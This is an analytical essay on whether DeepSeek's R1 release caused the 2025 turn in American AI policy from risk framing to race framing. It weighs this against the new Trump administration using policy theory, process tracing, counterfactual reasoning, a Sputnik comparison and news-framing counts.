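# Whether DeepSeek caused the 2025 shift from AI risk to AI race, or coincided with it

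## What changed in AI debate in early 2025, and what did DeepSeek release?

During the first half of 2025, American debate about artificial intelligence shifted from limiting the technology's dangers to winning a race with China. Many accounts credit the shift to DeepSeek, an AI developer in Hangzhou, China, which released a model called R1 on 20 January 2025. A week later, R1 was world news. But Donald Trump also returned to the White House on 20 January, and he revoked his predecessor's main order on AI that day. Over the next three days, he hosted the launch of an enormous data-centre project and signed his own AI order. DeepSeek may have caused the shift, sped it up, or only coincided with it.

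This section distinguishes two ways of talking about AI, risk framing and race framing. Risk framing treats AI's possible harms, from misuse to loss of human control, as the main question for policy. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 (the Biden AI order) is an example. CSET, a Georgetown University centre that studies emerging technology and security, explained in its February 2025 newsletter that the order required developers of particularly powerful models to share details of their training and the results of red-teaming, which means deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave. Race framing treats AI as a contest between countries, usually the United States and China, which one side must win. David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, used this framing in July 2025 when he said it was "very important that America continues to be the dominant power in AI", as quoted in the BBC's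 *It shocked the market but has China's DeepSeek changed AI?* (2025).

The race turn is the shift in American politics, industry and news from framing AI mainly as a risk to framing it mainly as a race. It was a change of emphasis, since a person can fear AI and also want the United States to build it first. People began to expect concern about the race, rather than concern about risk, to settle policy arguments.

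### DeepSeek, V3 and R1

Liang Wenfeng founded DeepSeek in July 2023 with money from High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund he had co-founded. In late December 2024 the company released V3, a general-purpose large language model, which learns to predict the next word in text and can then answer questions or write programs. Less than a month later it released R1, a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length in writing before answering. OpenAI's o1 was the leading American reasoning model at the time.

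According to *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), the team built R1 from the base version of V3. They gave the model problems in mathematics, coding and logic whose answers a program could check. The model made 16 attempts at each problem, the program scored them by fixed rules, and training made the attempts that scored above the group's average more likely. The model had no worked solutions to imitate. During this training, its score on AIME, a mathematics competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its working was hard to read and mixed English and Chinese, so the team gave the released version further rounds of training on example conversations and human preferences.

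R1 performed close to o1, which put it near the American frontier but not ahead of it. It scored 79.8% on AIME against o1's 79.2%, and 71.5% against 75.7% on a set of PhD-level science questions. On short factual questions it was well behind, at 30.1% against 47.0%. These are DeepSeek's own comparisons, and Guo and colleagues took o1's scores from official reports because they could not easily access the model from mainland China. Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one, provides a rough outside check. On 24 January, R1 shared first place there with o1 and a Google model in the ranking that corrects for style.

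DeepSeek also published R1's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, so anyone can download it for free and run it on their own machines. Its MIT licence lets them modify the model and sell what they make. OpenAI had not released an open model of this kind for years.

R1's low cost did as much as its test scores to make it famous, and people often misreport that cost. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) reports 2.788 million hours of work by Nvidia H800 chips, which comes to $5.576 million at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. That total excludes all the earlier research and experiments. Turning V3 into R1 took another 147,000 hours, or $294,000 at the same price, but DeepSeek disclosed that number only with a peer-reviewed version of the R1 paper in September 2025, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. The $6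 million figure that startled people in January, which the BBC article attaches to R1, was the cost of V3's final training run and had been public for a month.

DeepSeek's saving was real but a good deal smaller than the headlines implied. The BBC compared its reported training cost with the $5 billion that OpenAI spent in 2024, a ratio of nearly 900 to 1, but that sets one training run against a whole company's spending for a year. CSET offered a closer comparison, citing a statement by Dario Amodei, who heads the American developer Anthropic, that training Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost "a few $10M's". Amodei added that costs were falling quickly across the industry and that V3 was in line with the trend. CSET's analysts thought DeepSeek had probably spent closer to $1 billion in total, including its stock of chips and earlier research.

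Even so, the surprise was reasonable. Wendy Chang, an analyst at the Mercator Institute for China Studies, told the BBC that until then people had seen Chinese language models as competitive but always behind the best Western ones. American export controls were meant to keep them behind. The United States had restricted sales of its most powerful AI chips to China since October 2022, and DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, which Nvidia had designed to comply with those limits. The United States restricted the H800 too in October 2023. Specialists had less reason to be surprised in late January, because they had already seen much of this in V3, which CSET had covered in the previous month's newsletter.

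### Two Senate hearings

*AI Policy in Congress Mid-2025* (2025) shows the shift most clearly, by comparing two hearings held almost exactly two years apart. It was published by the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation.

On 16 May 2023 a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held a hearing titled "Oversight of A.I.: Rules for Artificial Intelligence". Its chairman, the Democrat Richard Blumenthal, began by playing remarks written by ChatGPT and spoken by a software clone of his voice. According to the official record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), he called the session the first in a series "intended to write the rules of AI", and he wanted companies to test their systems, disclose known risks and give independent researchers access. Josh Hawley, the senior Republican, asked whether AI would turn out more like the printing press or the atom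 bomb. Senators of both parties backed a new federal agency for AI; the law firm Pillsbury listed Durbin, Graham, Welch and Booker among them. Hawley mentioned China in his opening remarks, as one more place where people were developing a technology that might advance faster than their ethics.

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, went further than many industry witnesses would have by proposing an American or global agency that would license powerful AI systems and could revoke a developer's licence for breaking its safety standards.

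On 8 May 2025, the Senate Commerce Committee held a hearing titled "Winning the AI Race". Ted Cruz, its Republican chairman, called the hearing to examine how "removing regulatory barriers" could secure American dominance (Senate Commerce Committee, *Chairman Cruz Announces Full Committee Hearing on May 8th*, 2025). "America has to beat China in the AI race," Cruz said in his opening statement, and he presented European-style regulation as the way to lose (Lima-Strong, *Transcript*, 2025). Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, disagreed with him and still wanted federal standards, but she accepted that the US was in a race. She said she was "all for winning" and warned of "another Huawei", referring to the Chinese telecoms company whose equipment American officials had tried to remove from networks (Lima-Strong, 2025).

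Altman also returned to Congress, for his first testimony there in two years. *Sam Altman urges lawmakers against regulations that could 'slow down' U.S.* (Goldman, 2025) reports that he said it would be "disastrous" to make developers vet their systems with the government before release. Asked whether the federal standards institute, NIST, should set standards for AI, he said he did not think the country needed it, though it could help. In 2023 he had asked for a government body to license developers. Licensing a developer differs from checking each new model, but both put a government body between a company and its product, which Altman now argued against. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, guessed that Altman was representing his business and fitting in with the mood, which had changed a great deal.

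Different committees held the two hearings, and control of the Senate had changed in between, so some of the contrast reflects who chose the title and the witnesses. Altman is better evidence than the senators because he testified at both. Cantwell's remarks also show that the race framing extended beyond Cruz's party. But the hearings were two years apart, and an election, a new president's first orders and the release of R1 all came between them, so they can't show when the debate shifted. Cruz's opening statement in 2025 mentioned the Biden AI order, Europe and the new data centres in Texas, but not DeepSeek.

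### What turned, and in what order

"The debate" covers at least three things, and they need not have moved together or for the same reason.

By May 2025, the Associated Press was describing a race between companies and countries as the background to the Senate hearing, in a report that PBS carried as *OpenAI co-founder Sam Altman testifies on AI competition in Senate hearing* (2025). Attention to DeepSeek itself faded much sooner. Six months after R1's release, the BBC observed that the app had largely dropped out of the headlines.

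Politicians and executives change their public statements more slowly, and they have their own reasons for changing them. In 2025, Altman was speaking to a government that had made clear that it disliked AI rules.

Government action shifted only partly from risk to race. In Washington, the new administration revoked the Biden AI order and converted the federal AI Safety Institute into a Center for AI Standards and Innovation. State lawmakers, however, continued to regulate AI after DeepSeek's release. R Street Institute put the number of AI bills in the first four months of 2025 at over 1,000, most of them in state legislatures, and New York's legislature passed a bill that would place safety duties on the largest developers.

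The order of events matters a great deal for all three.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Late December 2024 | DeepSeek releases V3 |
| 20 January 2025 | DeepSeek releases R1 |
| 20 January 2025 | President Trump revokes the Biden AI order |
| 21 January 2025 | OpenAI and partners announce Stargate, an AI data-centre venture of up to $500 billion, at the White House |
| 23 January 2025 | Trump signs his own AI order, which makes American dominance the aim of policy |
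| 27 January 2025 | Nvidia's share price falls about 17% in a day as DeepSeek becomes world news |
| 10–11 February 2025 | Governments and companies meet at the Paris AI summit |
| July 2025 | The Trump administration publishes its AI Action Plan |

R1 became famous a week after its release. The BBC dates the surge of public interest to the weekend before the market fell on Monday, January 27. The revocation, Stargate and the Trump AI order all came in the days before that weekend. This sequence is easy to miss because most people remember all of it as "January 2025". Even CSET's newsletter conflated the revocation on the 20th with the order on the 23rd.

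The White House made its first decisions before the public alarm about R1, so that alarm cannot explain them. DeepSeek may still have influenced them, because V3 had been public since December and an official who followed Chinese AI could have drawn conclusions from it well before investors did.

### The two claims

According to one account, DeepSeek caused the shift from AI risk to AI race. It holds that before R1, American politicians could talk about racing China without much urgency because China appeared to be losing. In this view, R1 made China a credible rival, so opponents of regulation could point to a Chinese model level with OpenAI's and ask what the US would lose by delaying six months. Chang told the BBC that DeepSeek had shown the world that Chinese AI was competitive, and the BBC's reporter added that American developers had capitalized on the shift. This evidence bears most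 directly on how people saw the rivalry. The account also requires that this new perception pushed talk of risk aside.

The other account is that DeepSeek coincided with a turn already under way. R Street Institute attributes the new mood in Congress, and probably Altman's change of position, to the change of president, and does not mention DeepSeek. Fox Business' *China winning AI race would be 'catastrophic,' says Ted Cruz* reported that Cruz said after the hearing that Washington was now focused on beating China because voters had elected Trump and a Republican Congress. As a Republican senator, Cruz has an obvious interest in that explanation, and R Street Institute welcomed the policies it was describing, but their account fits the dates in the table.

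DeepSeek could also have strengthened a shift it did not start, or changed news coverage without changing policy.

Whether DeepSeek caused the shift matters because the cause affects how easily the shift could be reversed. If one shock caused it, it should weaken as the shock fades, and accurate information about what V3 cost or which chips DeepSeek used should help. If it came from an election and from what AI companies wanted from a new government, correcting the record on DeepSeek would change very little. People who want risk back at the centre of policy would have to persuade those in office or wait for their successors. A shift with one recent cause should generally be easier to reverse than one with several older causes, although even a brief scare can leave behind laws and contracts that outlast it.

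## What would show that DeepSeek caused the change rather than coincided with it?

The claim that DeepSeek caused the shift from AI risk to AI race can mean several things, some much easier to defend than others.

The strongest claim is that R1 was a but-for cause, meaning that if DeepSeek had not released it, American politicians, companies and journalists would have gone on treating AI mainly as a risk through 2025. A weaker claim is that R1 was a contributing cause. In that case the shift to a race was coming anyway, and R1 brought it forward by a few months or made it sharper. The shift could also have been overdetermined, meaning that either R1 or the new administration would have been enough to cause it without the other.

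Officials and executives may have already decided to loosen AI rules and build data centres, and then cited DeepSeek's R1 model as a pretext because it helped them sell the decision. Or R1 may have become famous in the same weeks as the shift from AI risk to AI race without affecting anything important about it. A pretext can also be a contributing cause. If citing R1 won over a senator who would otherwise have voted no, then R1 changed the result, even if the person citing it did so cynically.

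Each answer also has to specify an outcome. R1 could be the but-for cause of a week of headlines and still have only coincided with the Trump AI order. The political scientist James Fearon (1991), in *Counterfactuals and Hypothesis Testing in Political Science*, points out that explaining why an event happened means explaining why it happened rather than something else. "DeepSeek caused the race turn" might mean that risk framing would otherwise have survived the year, or only that the turn would otherwise have come in the summer. Evidence that risk framing was already in decline would count heavily against the first claim, but R1 could still have brought the turn forward.

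Even if R1 was alarming enough to produce the race turn by itself, it doesn't follow that it did. Levy (2015) explains in *Counterfactuals, Causal Inference, and Historical Analysis* that when one thing is enough to produce an outcome, we still can't say for certain what would happen without it, because something else may also be enough. Removing it does close off one path to the outcome, which presumably makes the outcome somewhat less likely.

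The but-for test has the opposite fault of counting too many things as causes. Pascal suggested that a shorter nose on Cleopatra would have changed history, and Fearon asks whether that makes her nose a cause of the First World War. Similarly, R1 would not have existed without the trading profits of the hedge fund High-Flyer, but nobody would list those profits among the causes of a Senate hearing. One of Fearon's solutions is to require that a cause make the outcome distinctly more likely than the many other things that could have followed. Cleopatra's nose fails that requirement. R1 might meet it as a cause of a burst of talk about China, but is less likely to meet it as a cause of the repeal of a particular rule.

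### How an event turns into a policy

John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) provides a theory that political scientists apply to sudden events like the one in late January. As DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis describe it, the theory tries to explain policymaking when people can think about the same problem in more than one way. Kingdon divided the process into three streams: problems that people want solved, proposals that specialists have already worked out, and politics, meaning elections, public mood and interest-group pressure. The streams run mostly independently, and a policy gets its chance when they meet during a short "policy window". According to Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026), a window can open because of an outside crisis or because advocates, whom Kingdon called policy entrepreneurs, work to bring the streams together.

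A focusing event is a sudden, widely noticed event that advocates use to push an issue or a ready-made proposal. In *After Disaster*, Thomas Birkland studied earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents as focusing events. He later argued that Kingdon's original idea of a focusing event was too broad, and preferred to keep the term for sudden, unpredictable events that push everything else off the agenda (Birkland 2018). His lecture slides on MIT OpenCourseWare add that the event must cause or threaten harm, affect a particular community, and become known to the public and the elite at almost the same time.

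That last condition affects which date to use for the DeepSeek shock. If there was a focusing event, it was the news of 25–27 January, which reached the public and the elite at the same time. The release of R1 a week earlier doesn't meet the condition, because few people outside the field noticed it.

The theory also makes it harder to dismiss DeepSeek as a cause just because a policy predates R1. Advocates usually have their proposals ready before an event, so we would expect to find a draft from 2024 even if R1 was the reason a government adopted it in 2025. R1 would then explain the policy's timing much better than its content. Birkland notes that events give advocates rhetoric that makes their arguments more effective. He says the idea that this speeds up adoption is appealing but needs careful examination.

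But elections also open policy windows. Brookings gives a change of elected leadership as the obvious example of a shift in the politics stream, and the United States had one on 20 January, a week before the DeepSeek news. Advocates of light regulation therefore already had an opening. Maricopa Community Colleges' *Policy Streams and “Windows” of Opportunity* quotes Kingdon as writing that people who miss one opportunity have to wait for the next. With sympathetic officials newly in office, these advocates may not have needed a second opening.

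Quotations about DeepSeek are weaker evidence of causation than they look, because advocates would cite R1 just as readily whether it changed their minds or they had already made them up in November 2024. To tell these cases apart, we need to know what the advocates wanted before R1 was released.

### Following a decision

Process tracing is the method for finding out whether DeepSeek caused the change. The researcher reconstructs a decision step by step from drafts, dates, letters and testimony, and asks which explanation fits each step. The political scientist Stephen Van Evera sorted the tests used in process tracing by how much they prove, and BetterEvaluation, an online guide for programme evaluators, describes the main ones.

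A hoop test sets a condition that an explanation must meet to stay in contention. Failing the test eliminates the explanation, while passing lends it some support without proving it. The basic hoop test for DeepSeek is whether people had heard of it before they supposedly reacted to it. Public alarm about R1 fails as an explanation of the Trump AI order because the order came before the alarm. An official's private worry about V3 passes, but so would many false explanations.

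Smoking-gun evidence strongly supports an explanation if found, but its absence weakens the explanation only somewhat. An example would be two drafts of a policy, one from mid-January that kept a safety requirement and one from February that dropped it, with a note giving DeepSeek as the reason. A doubly decisive test confirms one explanation and rules out its rivals. BetterEvaluation warns that such evidence is rarely available, and it would be even rarer for decisions made inside a White House less than two years ago.

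Failing to find a mention of DeepSeek is better evidence when a researcher can search the whole record. TASO's *Process tracing briefing*, from a British centre that evaluates university-access programmes, borrows an example from the political scientists Andrew Bennett and Jeffrey Checkel: if you feel in your pocket for change and find none, you have good evidence that there isn't any. Most government drafts are out of reach, so not finding DeepSeek in the published ones proves little. But a researcher can read all of a speech, and Cruz's opening statement in May 2025 did not mention DeepSeek, which is modest evidence that R1 was not central to his argument.

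TASO also quotes Bennett and Checkel's warning against "just so" stories, which explain away awkward facts one at a time. Anyone who changes the claimed cause from R1 to V3 after learning the dates is making a new claim, which may be true but needs its own evidence, such as a briefing or an email from before 23 January. Similarly, showing that the election mattered doesn't show that DeepSeek didn't, since both could have contributed to the shift.

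### Counting articles

News coverage allows a more numerical approach, the interrupted time series. The researcher measures something at regular intervals, fits the trend before an event, extends that trend forward, and compares it with what happened. A common form is

*y* = *a* + *bt* + *cD* + *d*(*t* − *T*)*D* + *e*

where *y* is the share of AI articles that use race framing, *t* is time, *T* is the date of the event, and *D* is 0 before that date and 1 from it onward. The old trend is *a* + *bt*. The number *c* measures the sudden jump at the event, *d* measures any change in slope afterwards, and *e* is everything else.

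The figures below are invented to show how the method works. They assume the same number of AI articles every day.

| Period | Race-framed share of AI articles (invented) |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | 20% |
| November 2024 | 21% |
| December 2024 | 22% |
| January 2025, whole month | 32% |
| of which 1–19 January | 23% |
| of which 20–23 January | 35% |
| of which 24–31 January | 52% |

A researcher with only the monthly numbers would see a share rising by one point a month, expect 23% in January, and find 32%. The nine-point jump is real, but the monthly numbers can't show what caused it, because the inauguration, Stargate, the Trump AI order and R1 all fall in the same month.

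Daily figures help, but they can't settle how much of the rise DeepSeek caused. The share rises by 12 points, from 23% to 35%, in the four days from the inauguration to the Trump AI order, before the general public had heard of DeepSeek. It rises by another 17 points from 24 January. DeepSeek's part depends on what coverage would have done after 23 January with no DeepSeek news. If the share would have stayed at 35%, DeepSeek accounts for 17 points on 8 of the month's 31 days, which is 4.4 of the nine points. If interest in the inauguration would have faded and the share returned to 23%, DeepSeek accounts for 7.5. If reporters would have gone on writing about Stargate and the new order until the share reached 45%, DeepSeek accounts for only 1.8.

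More precise dates would narrow this down. An abrupt change on Friday the 24th would point to the order Trump had signed the day before, while one on Monday the 27th would point to DeepSeek and the market. Even then, DeepSeek released R1 on the day of the inauguration, so any early reaction among specialists would fall within the period used to measure the effect of politics. Fearon warns more generally that if a researcher leaves out a cause that tends to occur together with the one under study, the omitted cause's effects will be credited to the one under study.

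Publishing more articles late in the month could also raise the monthly share. If newspapers published three times as many AI articles a day from 24 January, the monthly share in the example would be 39% instead of 32%, even though no day's share had changed. An article about DeepSeek is also likely to use race framing because of its subject, so it would be sensible to have a separate count of articles that don't mention the company. If their share stayed at 35% in the last week of January, DeepSeek added stories about itself but didn't change the rest of the coverage. If their share rose too, that would suggest R1 had changed how journalists wrote about AI in general.

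### What makes a good "what if"

All of these calculations rest on a counterfactual, a reasoned account of what would have happened had one thing been different. Fearon argues that a researcher with only one case can't avoid this. Statisticians count degrees of freedom as the number of cases minus the number of explanatory variables minus one, which gives minus one when January 2025 is the only case and DeepSeek the only proposed cause. So the researcher has to add cases, either by finding similar real ones or by imagining one in which the cause is absent.

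Philip Tetlock and Aaron Belkin set out six standards for counterfactual arguments in 1996: state the change and its result clearly, keep the assumptions consistent with one another, rewrite as little history as possible, respect established theory, respect established statistics, and draw out implications that someone could test elsewhere. Virmajoki discusses all six in *Squeezing Water out of Stones. On Historical Counterfactuals* (2020) and mostly accepts the ideas behind them. Levy reorganises them and adds several of his own.

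Stating the counterfactual clearly is harder than it sounds. Levy observes that "if Franz Ferdinand had not been assassinated" could mean that the gunman missed, that he killed only the archduke's wife, or that nobody tried, and Austria might have responded differently to each. "Without DeepSeek" is equally ambiguous. It could mean that the company never existed, and so never released V3, or that R1 came out but only specialists noticed, which would remove the panic but not the technical achievement.

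The rule about changing as little as possible favours accidents and near misses. Levy's examples include the 2000 presidential election, which a few ballots in Florida could have given to Al Gore. A delayed DeepSeek release or a calm Monday on the stock market would be a similarly small change. Virmajoki doesn't think the rule is universal, since a far-fetched change can still reveal a real dependence. But he agrees that it's useful in practice, because the stranger the imagined world is, the less there is to compare it with.

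The answer also depends on how one imagines the cause being removed. Virmajoki asks what he would have eaten had there been no oatmeal in his kitchen. If his children had finished it, he would have had bread, but if he had not gone shopping, there would have been no bread either. Supposing that R1 never appeared because American export controls had worked is like supposing he had not gone shopping, since effective controls would also have held back other Chinese developers and made Washington more confident. The imagined change must be compatible with the facts that the argument holds fixed, a requirement Fearon calls cotenability, borrowing the term from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Those facts should include events that were already scheduled, such as the inauguration on 20 January and the AI summit in Paris in February, which would have taken place with or without R1.

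DeepSeek's importance as a cause also depends on whether another event would soon have had the same effect. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, made this point about the 1965 Vietcong attack on the American base at Pleiku, which many people credit with triggering escalation in Vietnam. "Pleikus are like streetcars," he said, meaning that if you miss one, another will be along soon. Levy calls an event that puts history back on its old course a redirecting counterfactual. DeepSeek had potential substitutes. *DeepSeek's Latest Breakthrough Is Redefining AI Race*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that three other Chinese labs announced models just before the Lunar New Year that they claimed could match or beat OpenAI's o1. It is unclear whether any of them could have caused a comparable panic, since R1 was free to download and arrived with a startling story about cost.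 If one could have done so a few weeks later, R1 changed little beyond the timing of the turn to an AI race.

Predictions also get less reliable as the causal chain gets longer. Levy notes that the probability of an outcome at the end of a chain is the product of the probabilities of its steps. Five steps, each 80% likely given the one before, have about a 33% chance of all happening. A claim about what newspapers would have printed in February 2025 without R1 therefore deserves more trust than a claim about the AI Action Plan in July, because the second claim depends on what investors, journalists, politicians and the plan's drafters would have done.

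Once people know how something turned out, they tend to think it was bound to happen, which would make the shift to an AI race look inevitable after the election. They also make the opposite mistake of assuming that everything depended on a dramatic moment. *Did Sino-American Relations Have to Deteriorate?* (Scoblic, Karvetski and Tetlock, 2021) tested this second habit on a closely related subject. It drew on interviews with 15 experts, sorted opinion about China into four schools, and estimated how each school's forecasts would change if history had gone differently at four supposed turning points. Most forecasts hardly moved. For example, if Taiwan had spent more on defence, the most worried school's estimate of the chance of a Chinese military attack within ten years would have fallen from 39% to 32%. The paper calls such events "red herring hinges". The study was a pilot that estimated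 the experts' beliefs from interviews and writings, so it measures what their views imply, not what would have happened. It is still a good reason to doubt that a famous event must have been decisive.

### Sputnik

As soon as R1 became news, people compared it to Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, which the Soviet Union put into orbit on 4 October 1957. They usually meant a shock that wakes a country up. The history is more useful than that general comparison, because Americans responded with several measures and Sputnik played a different part in each.

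The best-known measure is the National Defense Education Act (NDEA), which President Eisenhower signed on 2 September 1958. It offered low-interest loans to students and fellowships to several thousand graduates, emphasizing science, mathematics and languages. Almost all of the argument for it predated Sputnik. Natural History's *Fellow Traveler* recounts that a presidential commission proposed in 1947 that a third of young Americans should graduate from a four-year college. Carl Elliott, the Alabama congressman who drafted the bill, won his seat in 1948 and went to Washington to create scholarships, according to a former staff member quoted in WHYY's *Why Sputnik’s signal still reverberates in U.S. classrooms*. Physics Today's *The impact of Sputnik on education* (2007) says school reform had been under discussion for most of a decade and the professional societies were ready to act.

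Even the race framing predated Sputnik. *Parents' Magazine* published an article titled "The Coming International Brains Race" in November 1956, eleven months before the launch. Bryn Mawr College's exhibition *Education in Crisis* includes the article.

Sputnik gave Elliott and his Senate ally, Lister Hill, a way to get the bill through. *The passing of the national defence act* is only an anonymous copy of an exhibit caption, but its account fits Kingdon's theory almost perfectly: a committee clerk named Stewart McClure suggested presenting an education bill as a defence measure, and the sponsors renamed it. A Senate history text reposted on Time.Graphics credits both Sputnik and Hill's readiness to seize the moment. The new label also led to loyalty oaths for students who took the loans, which Elliott's original wish for scholarships hardly required.

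Sputnik did not create the idea of federal help for students, but it at least contributed to the act. Similar ideas had waited so long that the act might not have passed in 1958 without Sputnik. Davis (2011), in *The NDEA and American Education*, calls the act a watershed in the history of American education, while Natural History describes it as a key but modest step. The National Science Foundation's budget, which Natural History reports tripled right after the launch, changed more abruptly and is easier to connect to the shock.

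The satellite and missile programmes depended much less on Sputnik. The Eisenhower administration had announced in July 1955 that it would launch a satellite during an international scientific programme planned for 1957–58, and work on the Atlas long-range missile was well under way. The United States would have launched a satellite anyway, but Sputnik made the work more urgent. The government let the Army's rocket team try alongside the Navy's existing project, and the Army's Explorer 1 reached orbit on 31 January 1958. It is harder to imagine Congress creating NASA by that July without Sputnik. Lyndon Johnson, then the Democratic leader in the Senate, also made use of the alarm by holding hearings on whether a Republican administration had let the country fall behind.

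Sputnik's effect is easier to isolate than DeepSeek's in one respect. The same president and Congress were in office before the launch in October 1957 and when the National Defense Education Act became law, so a researcher can hold party control roughly constant. In January 2025, the White House changed parties in the same month that DeepSeek released R1. Congress also took eleven months after Sputnik to pass the education act, so the AI Action Plan, which came six months after R1, is closer to the kind of measure that a shock could have shaped than anything Trump signed in his first week.

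### What each answer predicts

Some of the possible answers are hard to tell apart with American evidence alone. Late January would look much the same in the United States whether the shift required R1 or R1 and the new administration were each enough to cause it. Other countries offer the best comparison, because they got the DeepSeek news without a change of government that week. They also heard plenty about Trump, so the comparison is imperfect.

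| Answer | Sequence | Measured breaks | Documents | Other countries | Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| But-for cause | The main changes follow knowledge of V3 or R1 | A large break around 25–27 January, including in articles that don't mention DeepSeek; little change on 20–23 January | Officials planned to keep AI rules and dropped them because of DeepSeek | Race framing rises wherever R1 was big news | Weakens if China's challenge appears to fade, except where laws or contracts lock it in |
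| Contributing cause | The turn starts before R1 and speeds up afterwards | An existing rise jumps or steepens in late January | Older proposals advance faster or go further, with DeepSeek among the reasons | A smaller rise than in the United States | The extra push fades and the underlying shift remains |
| Overdetermination | Some changes precede the DeepSeek news; others follow it | Large breaks after both the inauguration and the DeepSeek news | Officials have sufficient political reasons to act, and the DeepSeek news would have moved them without those reasons | R1 produces a strong rise even where politics stayed the same | Survives the fading of either cause |
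| Pretext | Decisions come first and references to DeepSeek come later | Mentions of DeepSeek jump while policy keeps its earlier pace | Drafts stay the same apart from added references to DeepSeek | Politicians cite R1 for whatever they already wanted, including opposite policies | Policy continues after speakers stop mentioning DeepSeek |
| Coincidence | The turn follows the political calendar | A break on 20–23 January, and none in late January outside articles about DeepSeek | DeepSeek plays no part, even where officials explain their reasons at length | No rise, or one that follows local politics | DeepSeek's later successes and failures make no difference |

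## How far had race talk displaced risk talk before January 2025?

R1 could not have caused changes in the American debate that happened before its release. Talk of a race with China had been growing since about 2016, and talk of AI's dangers surged in 2023 and fell back in 2024. But that year it gave way mostly to enthusiasm for AI products, and China came up less often than the debate of 2025 would suggest.

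### Race talk before ChatGPT

When Ted Cruz told a Senate hearing in May 2025 that America had to beat China, he had been making a similar case for more than eight years. Roll Call's *Winning the AI ‘arms race’ holds appeal for both parties* recounts a hearing in the autumn of 2016, when he chaired the Commerce subcommittee that oversaw AI. "Ceding leadership in developing artificial intelligence to China, Russia and other foreign governments," he said, would put the United States at a technological disadvantage and could have grave implications for national security. DeepSeek was founded almost seven years later, so his argument did not originate with R1.

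In 2017 China's State Council, the country's cabinet, published the New Generation AI Development Plan. *Computational Power and the Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) quotes the plan's aim to "firmly seize the strategic initiative" in a new stage of international competition. The plan was for China to become the world's primary leader in AI by 2030, with a domestic industry worth $150 billion. The planners also named a lack of "high-end chips" as one reason the country lagged, a weakness American officials later targeted. In October 2018, according to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), Xi Jinping ordered China to occupy "the high ground in critical and core AI technologies".

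American executives were quick to cite the threat from China. Sam Altman did so in 2017 to seek billions of dollars in government money for OpenAI. He warned American intelligence officials that an "AGI Manhattan Project" was already under way in China, and said his company would need the money to keep pace. AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most mental work at least as well as the most capable people. One official later concluded that the claim "was just being used as a sales pitch." This account comes from a New Yorker report cited in *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a 2026 article from Transformer, a news site that covers AI politics.

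Mark Zuckerberg used competition with China to argue against regulation, whereas Altman had used it to seek money. Zuckerberg testified to the Senate in 2018 after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy had obtained the data of millions of Facebook users. He warned that if the United States restricted innovation in areas such as facial recognition, it would fall behind Chinese competitors working under different rules.

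By 2021 the National Security Commission on AI, created by Congress and chaired by Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt, had put China at the centre of American AI policy. It reported that "China's plans, resources and progress should concern all Americans." China was the main argument for its recommendations, which Transformer lists as more federal research money, a fivefold rise in Pentagon spending on AI, closer ties between the military and AI companies, and tighter export controls on chipmaking equipment.

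The Biden administration introduced its chip controls in October 2022. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) describes them as a decisive shift because they targeted the computing power behind the most advanced AI, whereas earlier restrictions had begun with particular firms. ChatGPT came out a month after the controls, so the US government was already acting on a rivalry with China over AI before the technology's dangers became front-page news.

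### What CSET counted

CSET, the Georgetown centre, has published the most careful count of race framing in the news, although it stops four years too early. Its first attempt covered more than 4,000 articles from Reuters, Defense One and Foreign Affairs between 2012 and 2019. Imbrie, Gelles and colleagues (2021), in *Contending Frames*, then searched 7.9 million English-language articles from 325 American news sources, published from 2012 to 2020. They found 125,567 that mentioned AI and looked in those for four frames, meaning ways of presenting the subject:

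- Competition: AI development as a race between two or more actors.
- Killer Robots: weapons that choose and attack targets without human supervision.
- World Without Work: AI that replaces human labour instead of assisting it.
- Economic Gold Rush: AI as a source of enormous productivity and wealth.

The software identified frames by their vocabulary. For example, it counted the Competition frame when AI appeared within 20 characters of a term such as "arms race", "Sputnik", "battle" or "rivalry". Only 3,207 articles, or 2.6% of those that mentioned AI, used any of the four frames. An article could use more than one.

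| Frame | Occurrences, 2012–2020 | Occurrences, 2020 | Share of AI articles, 2020 | Year its share peaked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | 1,702 | 728 | 1.3% | 2015 |
| World Without Work | 688 | 301 | 0.5% | 2015 |
| Economic Gold Rush | 670 | 337 | 0.6% | 2018 |
| Killer Robots | 480 | 96 | 0.2% | 2015 |

Competition was the most common frame, and in 2020 it appeared about as often as the other three together. About 43% of all Competition occurrences in those nine years fell in 2020, but this overstates the frame's rise because newspapers and agencies were also publishing far more about AI by then. As a share of AI articles, Competition peaked in 2015, declined, and then levelled off. Race framing did not reach a new high in this count after China's 2017 plan, although the plan may have alarmed Washington.

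The study's closest frames to risk are World Without Work and Killer Robots, whose search terms included "existential risk" and "threat to humanity". In 2020 these two frames together appeared 397 times, compared with 728 for Competition, so race talk seems to have been well ahead of risk talk before ChatGPT.

Much of that lead came from company press releases, however. Three services that distribute them (PR Newswire, PRWeb and Business Wire) account for 509 of the 1,702 Competition occurrences. Without these services, Competition has 1,193 occurrences over the nine years and the two danger frames have 1,054. The New York Times used the danger frames 200 times and Competition 105 times. Ordinary news coverage used the danger frames more, relative to Competition, than the headline result suggests.

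The frame also covers much more than China. Imbrie and colleagues counted rivalry between companies and the "battle for talent", and Google was the organisation that Competition articles mentioned most. A press release about an AI competition with prizes might well match the search terms too. To check for missed articles, the researchers read 250 from the collection and found six that the software should have caught. The same rate across all the AI articles would mean about 3,000 missed, nearly as many as the software found. Six cases are too few for a firm estimate, but enough to cast doubt on small differences between frames.

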